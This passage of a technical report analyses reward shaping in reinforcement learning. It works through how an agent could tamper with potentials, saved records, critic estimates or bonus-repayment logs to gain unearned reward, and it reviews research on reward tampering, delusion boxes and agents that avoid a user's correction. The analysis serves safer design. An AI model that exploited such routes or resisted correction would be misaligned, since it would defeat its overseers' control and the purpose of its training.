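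The other condition concerns the boundary terms. The 2012 proof cancels two infinite sums, the credits and the deductions, without mentioning a bound. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, redo this step with limits and find that the potential must be bounded or, if the run ends, zero at the end. When the potential changes, one bound has to cover all its versions. If its scale doubles at every step, no such bound exists, even though each version has a maximum.

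Behboudian and colleagues also found an error in a method that relied on the 2012 result. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed turning any advice into a potential Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state and is learned during training. They started the potential at zero and concluded that the leftover term, −Φ₀, would be zero too. But the leftover term is −Φ₀ only for the first decision. For a decision at a later step t, it is −Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

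An experiment demonstrated this in a grid of four squares, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. When it added Φₜ(s, a) back before comparing actions, it found the route. With good advice, though, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

A potential that depends only on the state avoids this problem. By the time the agent chooses an action, the code has already added the current state's potential to the reward and will subtract the same number whatever the agent does next.

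### A two-state exploit

Suppose the world has two states, A and B, and the agent can move between them in one step. The potential is 0 in A and 1 in B, multiplied by a scale that the agent can set as it moves. The agent starts in A, and γ = 0.9. At every step, the code computes both terms of the bonus with the newest scale.

The agent sets the scale to 3 and moves to B, for a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Then it sets the scale to 1 and moves back, for a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The discounted bonus for the round trip is 2.7 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and repeating the trip forever gives a discounted total of 1.8 / (1 − 0.81), or about 9.5 (derived here).

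Each of these bonuses has the correct form for a fixed potential, so someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. They are inconsistent across steps because the code uses a potential of 3 for B when the agent arrives but subtracts only 1 when it leaves.

If the code had stored the arrival value, the return trip would give a reward of −3 instead of −1. The round trip would then be worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0, however many times the agent repeated it. The agent could still set the scale to any value, but this would not raise its total.

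Without the stored value, the agent prefers cycling to taking a real reward of 9 that is one step away and ends the run. The profit also has no natural limit. For example, an agent that enters B at a scale of 300 and leaves at a scale of 1 makes about 1,416 (derived here).

An agent can gain reward this way without tampering if it can predict how the potential will change. Suppose the designers shrink the scale by 1 percent at each step and the code always uses the newest scale. The agent enters B at a scale of 1 and leaves at 0.99, then repeats the trip at smaller and smaller scales. Its total gain is about 0.04 (derived here). This is small, but it could be enough to make the agent loop in a task without real rewards on the way to the goal.

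### Relabelling old experience

Many learning algorithms keep a store of past steps, called a replay buffer, and train on each step repeatedly. When the potential changes, the bonuses in the buffer are out of date, so the designers have to decide whether to recompute ("relabel") them with the new potential.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two easily confused kinds of relabelling. In the first, the code recomputes both terms of every stored step with a single potential, so the bonuses have the form that the 1999 theorem covers. In the second, the code recomputes the arrival terms but keeps the old departure terms, and neither theorem applies.

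The two-state example shows how much this matters (derived here):

| How the code sets the bonuses | A to B | B to A | Total over endless cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest scale at each step: 3 on entering B, 1 on leaving | 2.7 | −1 | 9.5 |
| Stored arrival value | 2.7 | −3 | 0 |
| Both terms relabelled at scale 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| Both terms relabelled at scale 3 | 2.7 | −3 | 0 |
| Steps collected at scale 1, arrival terms relabelled at scale 3 | 2.7 | −1 | 9.5 |

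In the last row, the agent collected all its experience at one scale and may have done nothing wrong. The relabelling alone makes cycling look rewarding. If the scale had instead fallen from 3 to 1, the same mistake would have produced a loss of 9.5, and the agent would have learned to avoid B.

Relabelling both terms can let the agent increase its total bonus if it can influence the potential that the code uses. Suppose a run starts in B at a scale of 1 and its final potential is zero. With stored values, the bonuses add up to −1 whatever the agent does. If the code instead relabels the whole run using the final scale, the bonuses add up to minus that scale, so the agent gains 1 by setting the scale to zero just before the end (derived here). In the 1999 theorem, the starting potential is the same for every policy, but here the agent chooses it after the run has started.

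Even without tampering, relabelling changes the values the learner is trying to estimate. Suppose it has correctly learned at a scale of 1 that being in B is worth −1 in future bonuses. After the code relabels the buffer at a scale of 3, moving to B appears to be worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, although its true value is 0. The error lasts until the learner has lowered its estimate for B to −3 (derived here), and each new relabelling can cause it again.

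Storing both potentials with every step preserves the bonuses the agent actually received. But Fouad Bahrpeyma notes in the review that this does not give the learner a steady target either, because a batch drawn from the buffer mixes steps from many versions of the potential. One compromise is to change the potential only between blocks of training and empty the buffer each time, which wastes old experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options.

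The vision-language paper, a practical case, retrains its potential on a model's preferences between pairs of images, then recomputes the shaped rewards in the buffer. Bahrpeyma says the published description doesn't specify whether this refreshes one potential term or both. The most natural reading of the pseudocode is that it refreshes both. In that case, the 1999 theorem covers each version of the potential separately, but the 2012 theorem the paper cites does not cover the sequence of versions.

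The paper controls its boundary terms. Final states have a potential of zero, and all other potentials lie between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. This range also limits the damage from a mismatch while the agent collects experience. A retraining can affect only the state the agent occupies at that moment, so the agent can gain at most 0.9 from each retraining (derived here).

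### Paying for gains and ignoring losses

A bonus for learning can produce a mismatch without any change of scale. If designers reward increases in the agent's knowledge and ignore losses, the agent can forget without penalty and earn the bonus again by relearning. The agent that collected about 4.2 from its confidence register did this by repeatedly erasing and regaining 0.8.

If the code also subtracts 0.8 for each loss but leaves out the discount, the same cycle earns about 0.42 (derived here). With the full potential form, the cycle earns no more than leaving the register alone. Lidayan and colleagues describe converting existing bonuses to potential form as manual but straightforward.

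Forgetting can restore a curiosity bonus even when the agent has no plan to exploit it. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied a bonus based on a neural network's prediction errors, which should shrink as observations become familiar. But in the video game *Jamesbond*, the bonus for the opening screen kept rising during training, although the agent saw that screen at the start of every episode. As episodes grew longer, the network trained on more scenes between visits to the opening screen and forgot what it had learned there.

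One experiment tested how much forgetting visit counts harms an agent's performance in a task with a series of connected rooms. The agent received a bonus of 1/√N for seeing an observation with a visit count of N. With accurate counts, it reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when every count shrank by 0.05 percent per iteration, and it earned almost nothing at 0.1 percent. At that rate, a count halves in about 693 iterations without a visit, which raises the bonus for going back by 41 percent (calculated for this report). This agent could not control the forgetting, but an agent with that control could renew its bonuses whenever they ran low.

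Bonuses that reward any change in belief create a different problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares two ways of learning about a world defined by four random bits. One reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time.

A bonus equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities is larger for learning three bits one at a time than for learning all four at once. Learning all four moves the probabilities by 1.875 in one step, while learning three separately moves them by 1 each time, for a total of 3, or 2.71 with γ = 0.9 (derived here). Information gain is higher for learning all four, at 4 bits rather than 3.

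Viteri and colleagues consider only agents that update correctly. If an agent can edit its beliefs, even information gain may be unsafe, depending on how the designers calculate it. One common formula, which Viteri and colleagues use, measures how far the new belief p is from the old belief q:

Σ p log₂(p/q), summed over the possibilities.

For a correct learner, the expected value of this formula equals the expected fall in entropy, but the two measures differ when the agent forgets. Moving from a belief of 0.5 to 0.99 earns 0.92 bits under either measure. Moving back to 0.5 loses 0.92 bits if the bonus is the fall in entropy, but earns another 2.33 bits under the formula, which is never negative. With γ = 0.9, an agent that switched between the two beliefs forever would collect a discounted total of about 15.9 bits under the formula (derived here).

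Designers of exploration bonuses have found ways to prevent ordinary cycling. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes NovelD, a bonus for moving to a state that is more novel than the last one. Moving to a less novel state carries no penalty, so an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. To prevent this, NovelD gives the bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode.

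*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) likewise requires that a state never count as new again once the agent has visited it. Its agent explores software through a graphical interface and earns a reward when it causes new parts of the program's code to run. The record of which parts have run carries over when the browser returns to the start page.

Both safeguards depend on a record of past visits. They stop an agent that can only move around from earning the same bonuses repeatedly, but an agent that could clear the record would earn them again.

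Penalising losses is safer, provided that the penalty uses the same scale as the original reward. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) rewards falls in entropy and penalises rises, but it multiplies both by a weight that declines from one match to the next. Suppose the weight falls from 1 in the first match to 0.2 in the last. An agent that learns one bit in the first match and forgets it in the last receives 1, loses 0.2 and keeps 0.8. Because the weight only falls, the agent can't repeat this gain indefinitely. Without discounting, its total gain from the changing weight is at most 0.8 for each bit it could know (derived here). If the agent could raise the weight again, this limit would not hold.

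### A record the agent cannot edit

Designers can prevent the two-state exploit by having the training code save the potential it credits when the agent arrives in a state. On the next step, the code subtracts the saved number instead of computing the potential again. The guarantee holds against tampering only if the agent cannot change the saved number.

One objection is that the agent will now try to tamper with the record. If it can change a saved 3 to a 1, it recovers the whole 9.5. The record is a more attractive target than the potential, because the agent gains nothing by inflating the potential while the record is intact. An agent that left its confidence register at 0.2 but changed every saved value to −100 would collect about 902 (derived here).

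The saved value of the potential is much easier to protect than the beliefs and memory that feed into it. An agent must change its beliefs and memory to learn, so designers cannot simply lock everything that affects the potential. But the agent never needs to read or write the saved value, which is a single number for each step and can be held by a separate process with its own permissions.

Moving data out of the agent's network does not by itself prevent tampering. Hwang and colleagues reduced forgetting by saving copies of the curiosity network in long-term storage, which they describe as outside the agent. Further training can't change these copies, but an agent with access to that storage could still delete or replace them.

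A second process could also check the arithmetic. If the last potential in a run is zero, the discounted bonuses must add up to minus the first potential, however often the potential changed. In the two-state exploit they should add up to 0, but after ten round trips the agent has collected 8.3 (derived here). This check would catch programming mistakes as well as tampering. But it depends on a record of the bonuses and the first potential, and an agent that could also write to that record could make the figures agree.

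## Potentials built from the agent's own estimates

A saved record ensures that the code subtracts the same potential it credited, but it does not determine where that potential comes from. In several methods, the potential comes from something the agent is still learning, such as an estimate of the reward it can expect from each state. The potential therefore changes throughout training, even if the agent never tries to tamper with it. Each method relies on its own assumption to preserve the optimal policies, and some of these assumptions are much easier to break than others.

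### A potential learned from advice

People find it easier to approve of a single move than to rate every situation an agent might meet. The 2015 method of Harutyunyan and colleagues, called dynamic potential-based advice, turns such approval into a potential automatically. Let A(s, a) be the adviser's reward for taking action a in state s. The agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) alongside its policy, and after each step it makes the adjustment

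Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where a′ is its next action and β sets the size of the adjustment. Learning settles when the bracket averages zero, so that on average

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

The left side is the shaping term, so once the potential has settled, the agent receives the raw advice as its bonus. The method was designed to do this, but giving the agent a raw bonus is hard to reconcile with a promise of policy invariance, because such a bonus can make an agent ride in circles.

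The flaw described earlier, that the leftover potential is not the starting one, shows up when Behboudian and colleagues add the discounted bonuses from an arbitrary step t:

[γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″, a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′)] + … = −Φₜ(s, a).

The agent therefore learns

shaped value of a = real value of a − Φₜ(s, a).

After learning has settled, −Φₜ(s, a) is the discounted advice the agent can expect after taking a, so the agent ranks its actions by real reward plus future advice.

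This explains why bad advice made the method fail in the four-square grid described earlier. The discount factor there was 0.3, reaching the goal earned 1, and the adviser gave 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent beside the goal could step in for a return of 1. If it stepped away and back forever, it would collect advice rewards of 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 and so on, or about 1.10 in total (derived here). Because the reward favoured the wrong policy, more exploration could not help the agent.

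The original tests had not shown the flaw because they used only good advice. In one, the agent crossed a 20 × 20 grid to the bottom right corner, and the adviser rewarded moves right and down. In the other, it balanced a pole on a cart and received a bonus for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later repeated both tests, with a slightly different cart, and confirmed that the advice sped up learning.

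Adding Φₜ(s, a) back before comparing actions corrects their ranking, but it slows learning when the advice is good. Good advice keeps lowering Φ, so the value the agent adds back is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. Suppose an advised action received a bonus of 0.5 when its potential was −0.5, and the potential has since fallen to −0.8. Adding the potential back now subtracts 0.8, which leaves the action's estimated value 0.3 too low (derived here).

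Behboudian and colleagues therefore replaced the method with policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which keeps advice out of the reward altogether. The agent learns its action values Q from real rewards alone and learns Φ separately. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, only real reward affects the agent's choices. In the small grid, the agent found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. PIES also sped up learning in the large grid and the cart task. But the designers tuned C to the advice, using 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. This tuning is harder when nobody knows how good the advice is.

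An agent that can forge approval gains directly under the 2015 method, because the bonus eventually settles to the advice itself. With PIES, forged advice adds nothing to the agent's return, but it can still distort the agent's choices while ξ is above zero. The schedule that fades ξ to zero therefore has to run outside the agent's control.

### Using the value estimate as the potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested that a state's optimal value, the most reward an agent can expect from it, would make a good potential. Designers do not know that value in advance, since learning it is most of the task. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's latest estimate instead. If Qₙ(s, a) is its estimate for an action after n updates, and Vₙ(s) is the highest such estimate in state s, the potential is

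Φₙ(s) = ηVₙ(s),

where the designers choose the scale η. Putting this potential into the shaping term and then into the standard learning update gives

Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = R − ηVₙ(s) + γ(1 + η)Vₙ(s′),

averaged over the possible next states s′.

The estimate now appears in its own reward, so an error could feed on itself. Adamczyk and colleagues show that if the estimates are wrong by at most e, one update leaves them wrong by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)e. The errors are sure to shrink if that factor is below 1, which holds when

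−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

Within this range, the state values settle at V₀(s)/(1 + η), where V₀ is the optimal value without shaping, and the potential settles at ηV₀(s)/(1 + η). (The theorem as stated omits the η from the last numerator, but the proof includes it.) The learned value of each action is its real value minus that potential. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, two actions worth 10 and 8 settle at about 9.52 and 7.52 (derived here), so the better action still leads by 2.

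Invariance holds here even if the potential changes at every update, provided that it eventually converges. In Devlin and Kudenko's dynamic shaping, by contrast, the potential can keep changing forever, as long as the code later subtracts the same value it credited. Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that no fixed potential would produce the same sequence of updates.

They tested the method on 40 Atari video games, adding it to DQN and training for 10 million steps with five random seeds per setting. With the best nonzero η for each game, scores rose by more than 10 percent in 21 games, more than doubled in five, and fell in six. The median score rose from 45 to 60 percent of the human level. The per-game figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the best of six values of η after seeing the scores.

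The best scale overall was about 2. At the γ of 0.99 used in these tests, the proof covers positive scales only up to about 0.005, some 400 times smaller. Part of the explanation may be that the proof assumes full updates, whereas DQN moves its estimates only a little at a time. For example, in a state whose only action earns 1 and ends the run, full updates with η = 2 take the estimate from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and −5, and the swings keep growing. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.22, and settles at one third, as the formula predicts (derived here). This example does not prove that a large neural network will converge, and the Atari scores do not show that DQN's did.

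An agent could inflate this potential without gaining much. Suppose it adds a permanent error to the number the code uses as Φ but leaves its action values alone. The learned values then settle at the real values minus the inflated potential. That potential is still the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change (derived here). To break the guarantee, the agent would have to keep changing the potential so that learning never settled, or push η out of the safe range. It could also corrupt the action values, but this would damage its decisions with or without shaping.

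### Bonuses that the agent repays

Exploration bonuses often come from a neural network that changes throughout training, and nobody can write down the potential behind them. Forbes and colleagues get around this with a method they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). Any sequence of bonuses is already a difference of potentials if the potential is minus the total of the bonuses still to come. The code does not need to compute that total. It can add each bonus to the reward as usual and then, on the last step of the episode, subtract every bonus it has added, each scaled up to undo the discounting since then.

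Suppose an episode has four steps, γ = 0.9, and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first three. The last step subtracts 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9, or 3.72, from its reward. Discounted to the start, this deduction is 2.71, equal to the discounted sum of the three bonuses (derived here). The agent gains nothing by faking a bonus, because a false bonus of 100 on the first step adds 137 to the final deduction, which discounts back to 100.

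The proof requires that a bonus not depend on any action the agent takes later. After the agent's first two bonuses, any further bonus it receives will later be subtracted in full, so future bonuses don't affect its decision. The first two bonuses still have to be subtracted, and the value of that subtraction at this point is 2.35. If the agent can't change this amount, it lowers the value of every action equally. Most curiosity bonuses meet the requirement. Forbes and colleagues give empowerment as the main exception. It rewards an agent for being in a position to influence what happens next, and its size depends partly on what the agent does later.

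An agent that can tamper with the record of its debts breaks the same condition, even if the bonus itself is a safe kind. In the four-step example, the agent could keep the whole 2.71 by clearing the record just before the last step, or by ending the run in a way that skips the repayment code (both derived here).

Generalised reward matching lets the designers choose when each repayment falls due. A matching function states what share of each earlier bonus the code subtracts at each step. The shares for any one bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before its bonus. With a delay of one step, the bonus at step t becomes

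Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ,

apart from the first and last steps. A delay as long as the episode gives PBIM, and a delay of zero removes the bonus entirely. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based bonus meeting their condition for episodes has an equivalent in this form.

They tested the methods in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus shrank with each visit to a state in the episode, but the agent still got some bonus for loitering. The table gives their results for the largest bonus at γ = 0.995. "Centred" means that the code first subtracted the average bonus, so that most steps would not look good merely because the bonuses were taken back at the end.

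| Treatment of the bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Raw bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The centred versions learned sooner than the agent with the raw bonus and then wasted less time. However, the agent that subtracted the bonus at the end took about 14 more steps than the one that subtracted it after a single step, although both methods preserve the optimal policies.

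Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in deducting the bonuses much later, because the deduction is hard for the agent to discover and the bonuses keep guiding its exploration until it does. But an agent that overlooks the deduction also has a reason to forge bonuses. If the deduction comes at a last step beyond the agent's planning horizon, a false bonus of 100 looks like a net gain of 100 (derived here).

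### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Repayment cancels every bonus, including those that would never have misled the agent. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (most of whose authors also worked on PBIM) describes a correction that keeps those bonuses. The correction uses the agent's critics, the parts of the learner that estimate future reward. One estimates real reward and another estimates bonuses.

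Let V_E and V_I be the real reward and the bonuses that the current policy can expect from the present state. Let Q_E be the expected real reward after a particular action. The action also brings an immediate bonus F and later bonuses worth γV_I(s′). The code compares the action's total with the policy's total and calculates the gap

G = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)).

If the action is worse than the policy in real reward, the code adds the smaller of 0 and G − ε to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds the larger of 0 and G. Suppose the policy expects a real reward of 5 and bonuses of 3, for a total of 8 (figures derived here):

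| Action | Real reward | Bonuses, now and later | Total before | Correction | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 6 | 10 | Just over 2 downwards | Just under 8 |
| Shortcut | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 upwards | 8 |
| Waiting | 3 | 2 | 5 | None | 5 |

The detour loses real reward, but its bonus would have made the agent prefer it, so the code cuts that bonus. The shortcut was good but unrewarding, so the code raises its bonus. Waiting was already unattractive, so the code leaves its bonus unchanged.

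This method works even when episodes never end or bonuses depend on later actions. It can also preserve bonuses that no potential could express. For example, a bonus that duplicates the real reward cannot change the best policy, and the ideal version of the correction leaves it untouched. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which concerns bonuses that are safe in every environment, because the correction uses the values of the agent's particular environment. Those values have to be right, and the main proof assumes they are exact. The proof also assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing one action would be clearly better.

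The researchers tested it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which real rewards are so rare that agents usually need an exploration bonus to find any. They used random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The agent gets a larger bonus where the predictions are worse.

With bonuses taken back at the end of the episode, the agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99, the amount taken back for a first-step bonus grows about 10¹⁹-fold by the last step. Each version was run only once, but this growth follows from the arithmetic. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better, though still worse than the raw bonus. Under a variant of PIES, agents did well at first, then declined as the weight on the bonus approached zero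 halfway through training, and never recovered.

All three versions of the action-dependent correction beat PIES by a wide margin over 20 runs each. One version also beat the raw bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence given the number of comparisons. That version phased the correction in because critics are poor early in training, and it reached full strength only at the end, so the theorem did not cover most of the training that produced the best result.

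### If the critics are wrong

A potential can be very inaccurate and still preserve the best policy, because the code subtracts whatever it credited. The action-dependent correction may not preserve the best policy if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the real-reward critic estimates the detour's value at 5.5 instead of 4. The code then classifies the detour as a good action and does not remove its bonus. The detour's true total stays at 10, so the agent prefers it to a policy worth 8 (derived here).

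An error about bonuses can do as much harm. If the bonus critic expects the detour to bring 5 in bonuses when it will bring 6, the code cuts the detour's bonus by only 1, and the true total is 9. An underestimate larger than the safety margin ε, which was one ten-millionth in the experiments, is enough to make a bad action rank highest again, however much real reward the action loses (derived here). *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* argues that if the critics' errors are bounded, learning with the correction converges as well as learning without it. That argument assumes that the underlying algorithm drives the estimates towards their true values.

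Ordinary mistakes should fade. An agent that keeps taking the detour collects a real reward of 4 each time, and its critic learns this. An error is dangerous when experience does not correct it, for example because the agent controls what data the critic gets. An agent that wants more reward has a motive to create such an error, since the detour yields 10 if the critic overrates it and just under 8 otherwise.

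The agent would gain even more if it could write to the bonus critic. In the example, it could make the critic underestimate by 100 the bonuses available from the state after the shortcut, which would raise the correction from 1 to 101. On the next step, that state is the current one, so the low estimate reduces the policy's total and should lead to a matching deduction. But the correction for a good action is never negative. If the agent's next action is at least as good as its policy in real reward, the code deducts nothing, and the safeguard has given the agent an extra 100 that the original bonus did not offer (derived here).

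### A curiosity bonus with a fixed test

Lidayan and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove most of the learner's influence over the measurement. A curiosity bonus for prediction errors serves two purposes, to draw the agent to unfamiliar places and to improve its model of the world, and their repair gives each its own potential:

- For unfamiliar places, the potential of a state is the prediction error of a fixed model, which does not learn while it is in use.
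- For learning, the potential is the best accuracy that the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of recorded transitions.

The designers replace the model and the test from time to time, but only between episodes, because replacing the model during an episode could change a state's value between the agent's arrival and its departure.

The invariance argument combines two results from earlier sections. The fixed model's error is an ordinary potential over states, and the best accuracy so far is a bounded potential that cannot fall as long as the test stays the same.

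The repair closes several of the tampering routes described earlier, though some only under conditions (the assessment is derived here):

| Route | Closed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a noisy television | Yes | Random pictures do not improve the score on a fixed test, and the agent repays the state potential when it leaves |
| Forgetting and relearning | Yes | The record keeps the best score, so regaining it earns nothing |
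| Becoming certain without evidence | Largely | The test compares predictions with what happened |
| Choosing easy questions | If the designers choose the test | An agent that supplies the recorded transitions could fill them with trivial ones |
| Scrambling the camera before the run ends | If the final state potential is zero | Otherwise the agent keeps the high prediction error of its last observation |
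| Reading the answers or writing the score | No | The agent's model can reach full marks without learning anything else |

A test against outcomes is harder to fool than a measure of confidence, as the pipe robot shows. When its potential was its certainty, it could earn the maximum by overwriting one number. If the designers instead test its predictions on other pipes whose condition they know, a robot that becomes certain without looking will be right about half the time, while one that uses its sensor will be right 80 percent of the time (derived here).

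Keeping the best score does let a robot benefit from lucky guesses. If the test has ten yes-or-no questions, one set of random answers gets at least nine right about 1 percent of the time. A robot that tries 100 different sets has a 66 percent chance of doing so at least once (derived here), and the record never falls afterward. Lidayan and colleagues smoothed the distance record in Mountain Car because of lucky runs too. A longer test would also help, since guessing at least 90 of 100 answers correctly is practically impossible.

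## Which agents have a reason to tamper

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a signal-maximising agent, which plans to maximise the reward numbers it will receive. Such an agent gains by forging its potential wherever the bonuses don't cancel. Other agents evaluate their plans differently, and some have no reason to forge a number even if doing so would raise their reward. Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs with diagrams of what can influence what.

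### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions as squares, the rewards it maximises as diamonds, and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. The diagram must therefore contain a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For the agent with the confidence register, one such path runs from its action to the register, to the potential, and then to the bonus.

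Another path runs from the register to the real reward through the agent's later decisions, because the agent acts on what it remembers. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. An agent whose memory affects only its decisions therefore has no reason to falsify that memory. Computing a potential from the memory adds a path that bypasses the agent's decisions, and along that path a false memory can yield as much reward as a true one (derived here).

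*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that without such a path there can be no incentive to control a variable, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, some choices of numbers create an incentive, but others may not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same graphical criteria apply to intention, so an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that its decisions have no path to.

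The register shows why a path in the diagram is not enough to give an agent a reason to tamper. Two arrows leave the potential, one to the bonus on arrival and one to the next bonus, and their effects cancel. The diagram would look the same if the effects did not cancel, for example because the run ended between the two bonuses.

Removing the path gives a stronger guarantee because the result no longer depends on the numbers. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Users' opinions affect what they click on, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. The designers can instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward, provided the model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked on had their opinions not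 changed.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare their agents in the grid described earlier. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks until a user corrects it, and two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A signal-maximising agent that sets both rewards to +1 earns 2 per step with one rock and one diamond in the goal area, while the original and corrected functions would both give 0 (derived here).

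A current-function agent scores imagined futures with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for agents that can rewrite all their own code. If the current function rewards only rocks, the agent gains nothing by planning to switch on the reward for diamonds, because it still scores the diamonds in that plan at −1.

This agent may contradict itself over time. It could push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction from the user, and then spend several steps pushing the rocks out again. What it does about this depends on whether its plans take the change into account:

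| Agent | What it does about the tiles and the user | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-maximising | Sets both rewards to +1 and avoids correction | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function, foresees how its later selves will choose | Avoids both the tiles and the user | Rocks |
| Current-function, plans as if its function will never change | Leaves the tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

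The second agent protects its reward function because a later self with a different function would undo its work. This guards against accidental changes, but it also preserves the designers' mistake. The third agent chooses each action as though it would control all later ones, so it sees no benefit in protecting the function. It accepts the correction and does the intended task.

These results depend on three assumptions:

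- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The function scores states of the world, not later versions of itself.
- For the agent that foresees its later choices, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

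Some standard algorithms resemble the third agent in one respect. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what algorithms learn when something, such as a supervisor or a damaged motor, can change the agent's chosen action. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by assuming the best possible choice afterwards, settles on the policy that would be best if nothing changed its actions, so it has no incentive to evade the supervisor, but also none to avoid damage to itself. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the reward they collect, so they have an incentive to do both. Sarsa learns from the next action instead of the best one, and its incentives depend on whether it uses the action the policy chose or the one that was carried out.

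Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function. But Q-learning trains on whatever reward it receives. If it could see the tiles' settings and had tried the tiles often enough, it would learn to step on them (derived here).

### Rewards based on beliefs

An agent that plans with its present reward function can still falsify the function's inputs. If the function counts the diamonds in the agent's view, taping pictures of diamonds over the camera raises the score under the present function.

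*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed computing the reward from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one example, three yes-or-no variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1 percent chance of disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses, which makes this a simple delusion box.

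Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box. According to its model, false observations would hide the disruptions, so its guesses about the third variable would get worse. If it never saw true observations again, its guesses would eventually be no better than chance (derived here). Without the random disruptions, the agent could learn the pattern once and would then have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

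Everitt and colleagues work out more general conditions. Their agent has a predictive model, which condenses its past actions and observations into a belief, and its reward function scores that belief. The present model also supplies the beliefs in the agent's imagined futures. The same two kinds of planning then lead to different results:

- Claim 8 concerns an agent that foresees how its later selves will choose. It may have an instrumental goal to keep its predictive model from changing, since a later self with a different model could interpret the same observations differently and choose other actions.
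- Claim 9 concerns an agent that plans as if its model will never change. It has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private. Claim 9 also assumes that the agent plans as though its later selves will not treat the model as a source of information about the world.

A stable model prevents tampering with the inputs only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could seek out beliefs that the function wrongly counts as success. The agent's history must also contain enough information to determine whether it has done the task. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent's view is accurate at first, and adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes. Keeping track of the real diamonds behind the pictures therefore helps a model predict future observations.

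### From rewards to potentials

Everitt and colleagues analyse rewards for an intended task and leave intrinsic objectives, such as curiosity, for future work. Their argument can be extended to potentials in four steps (derived here):

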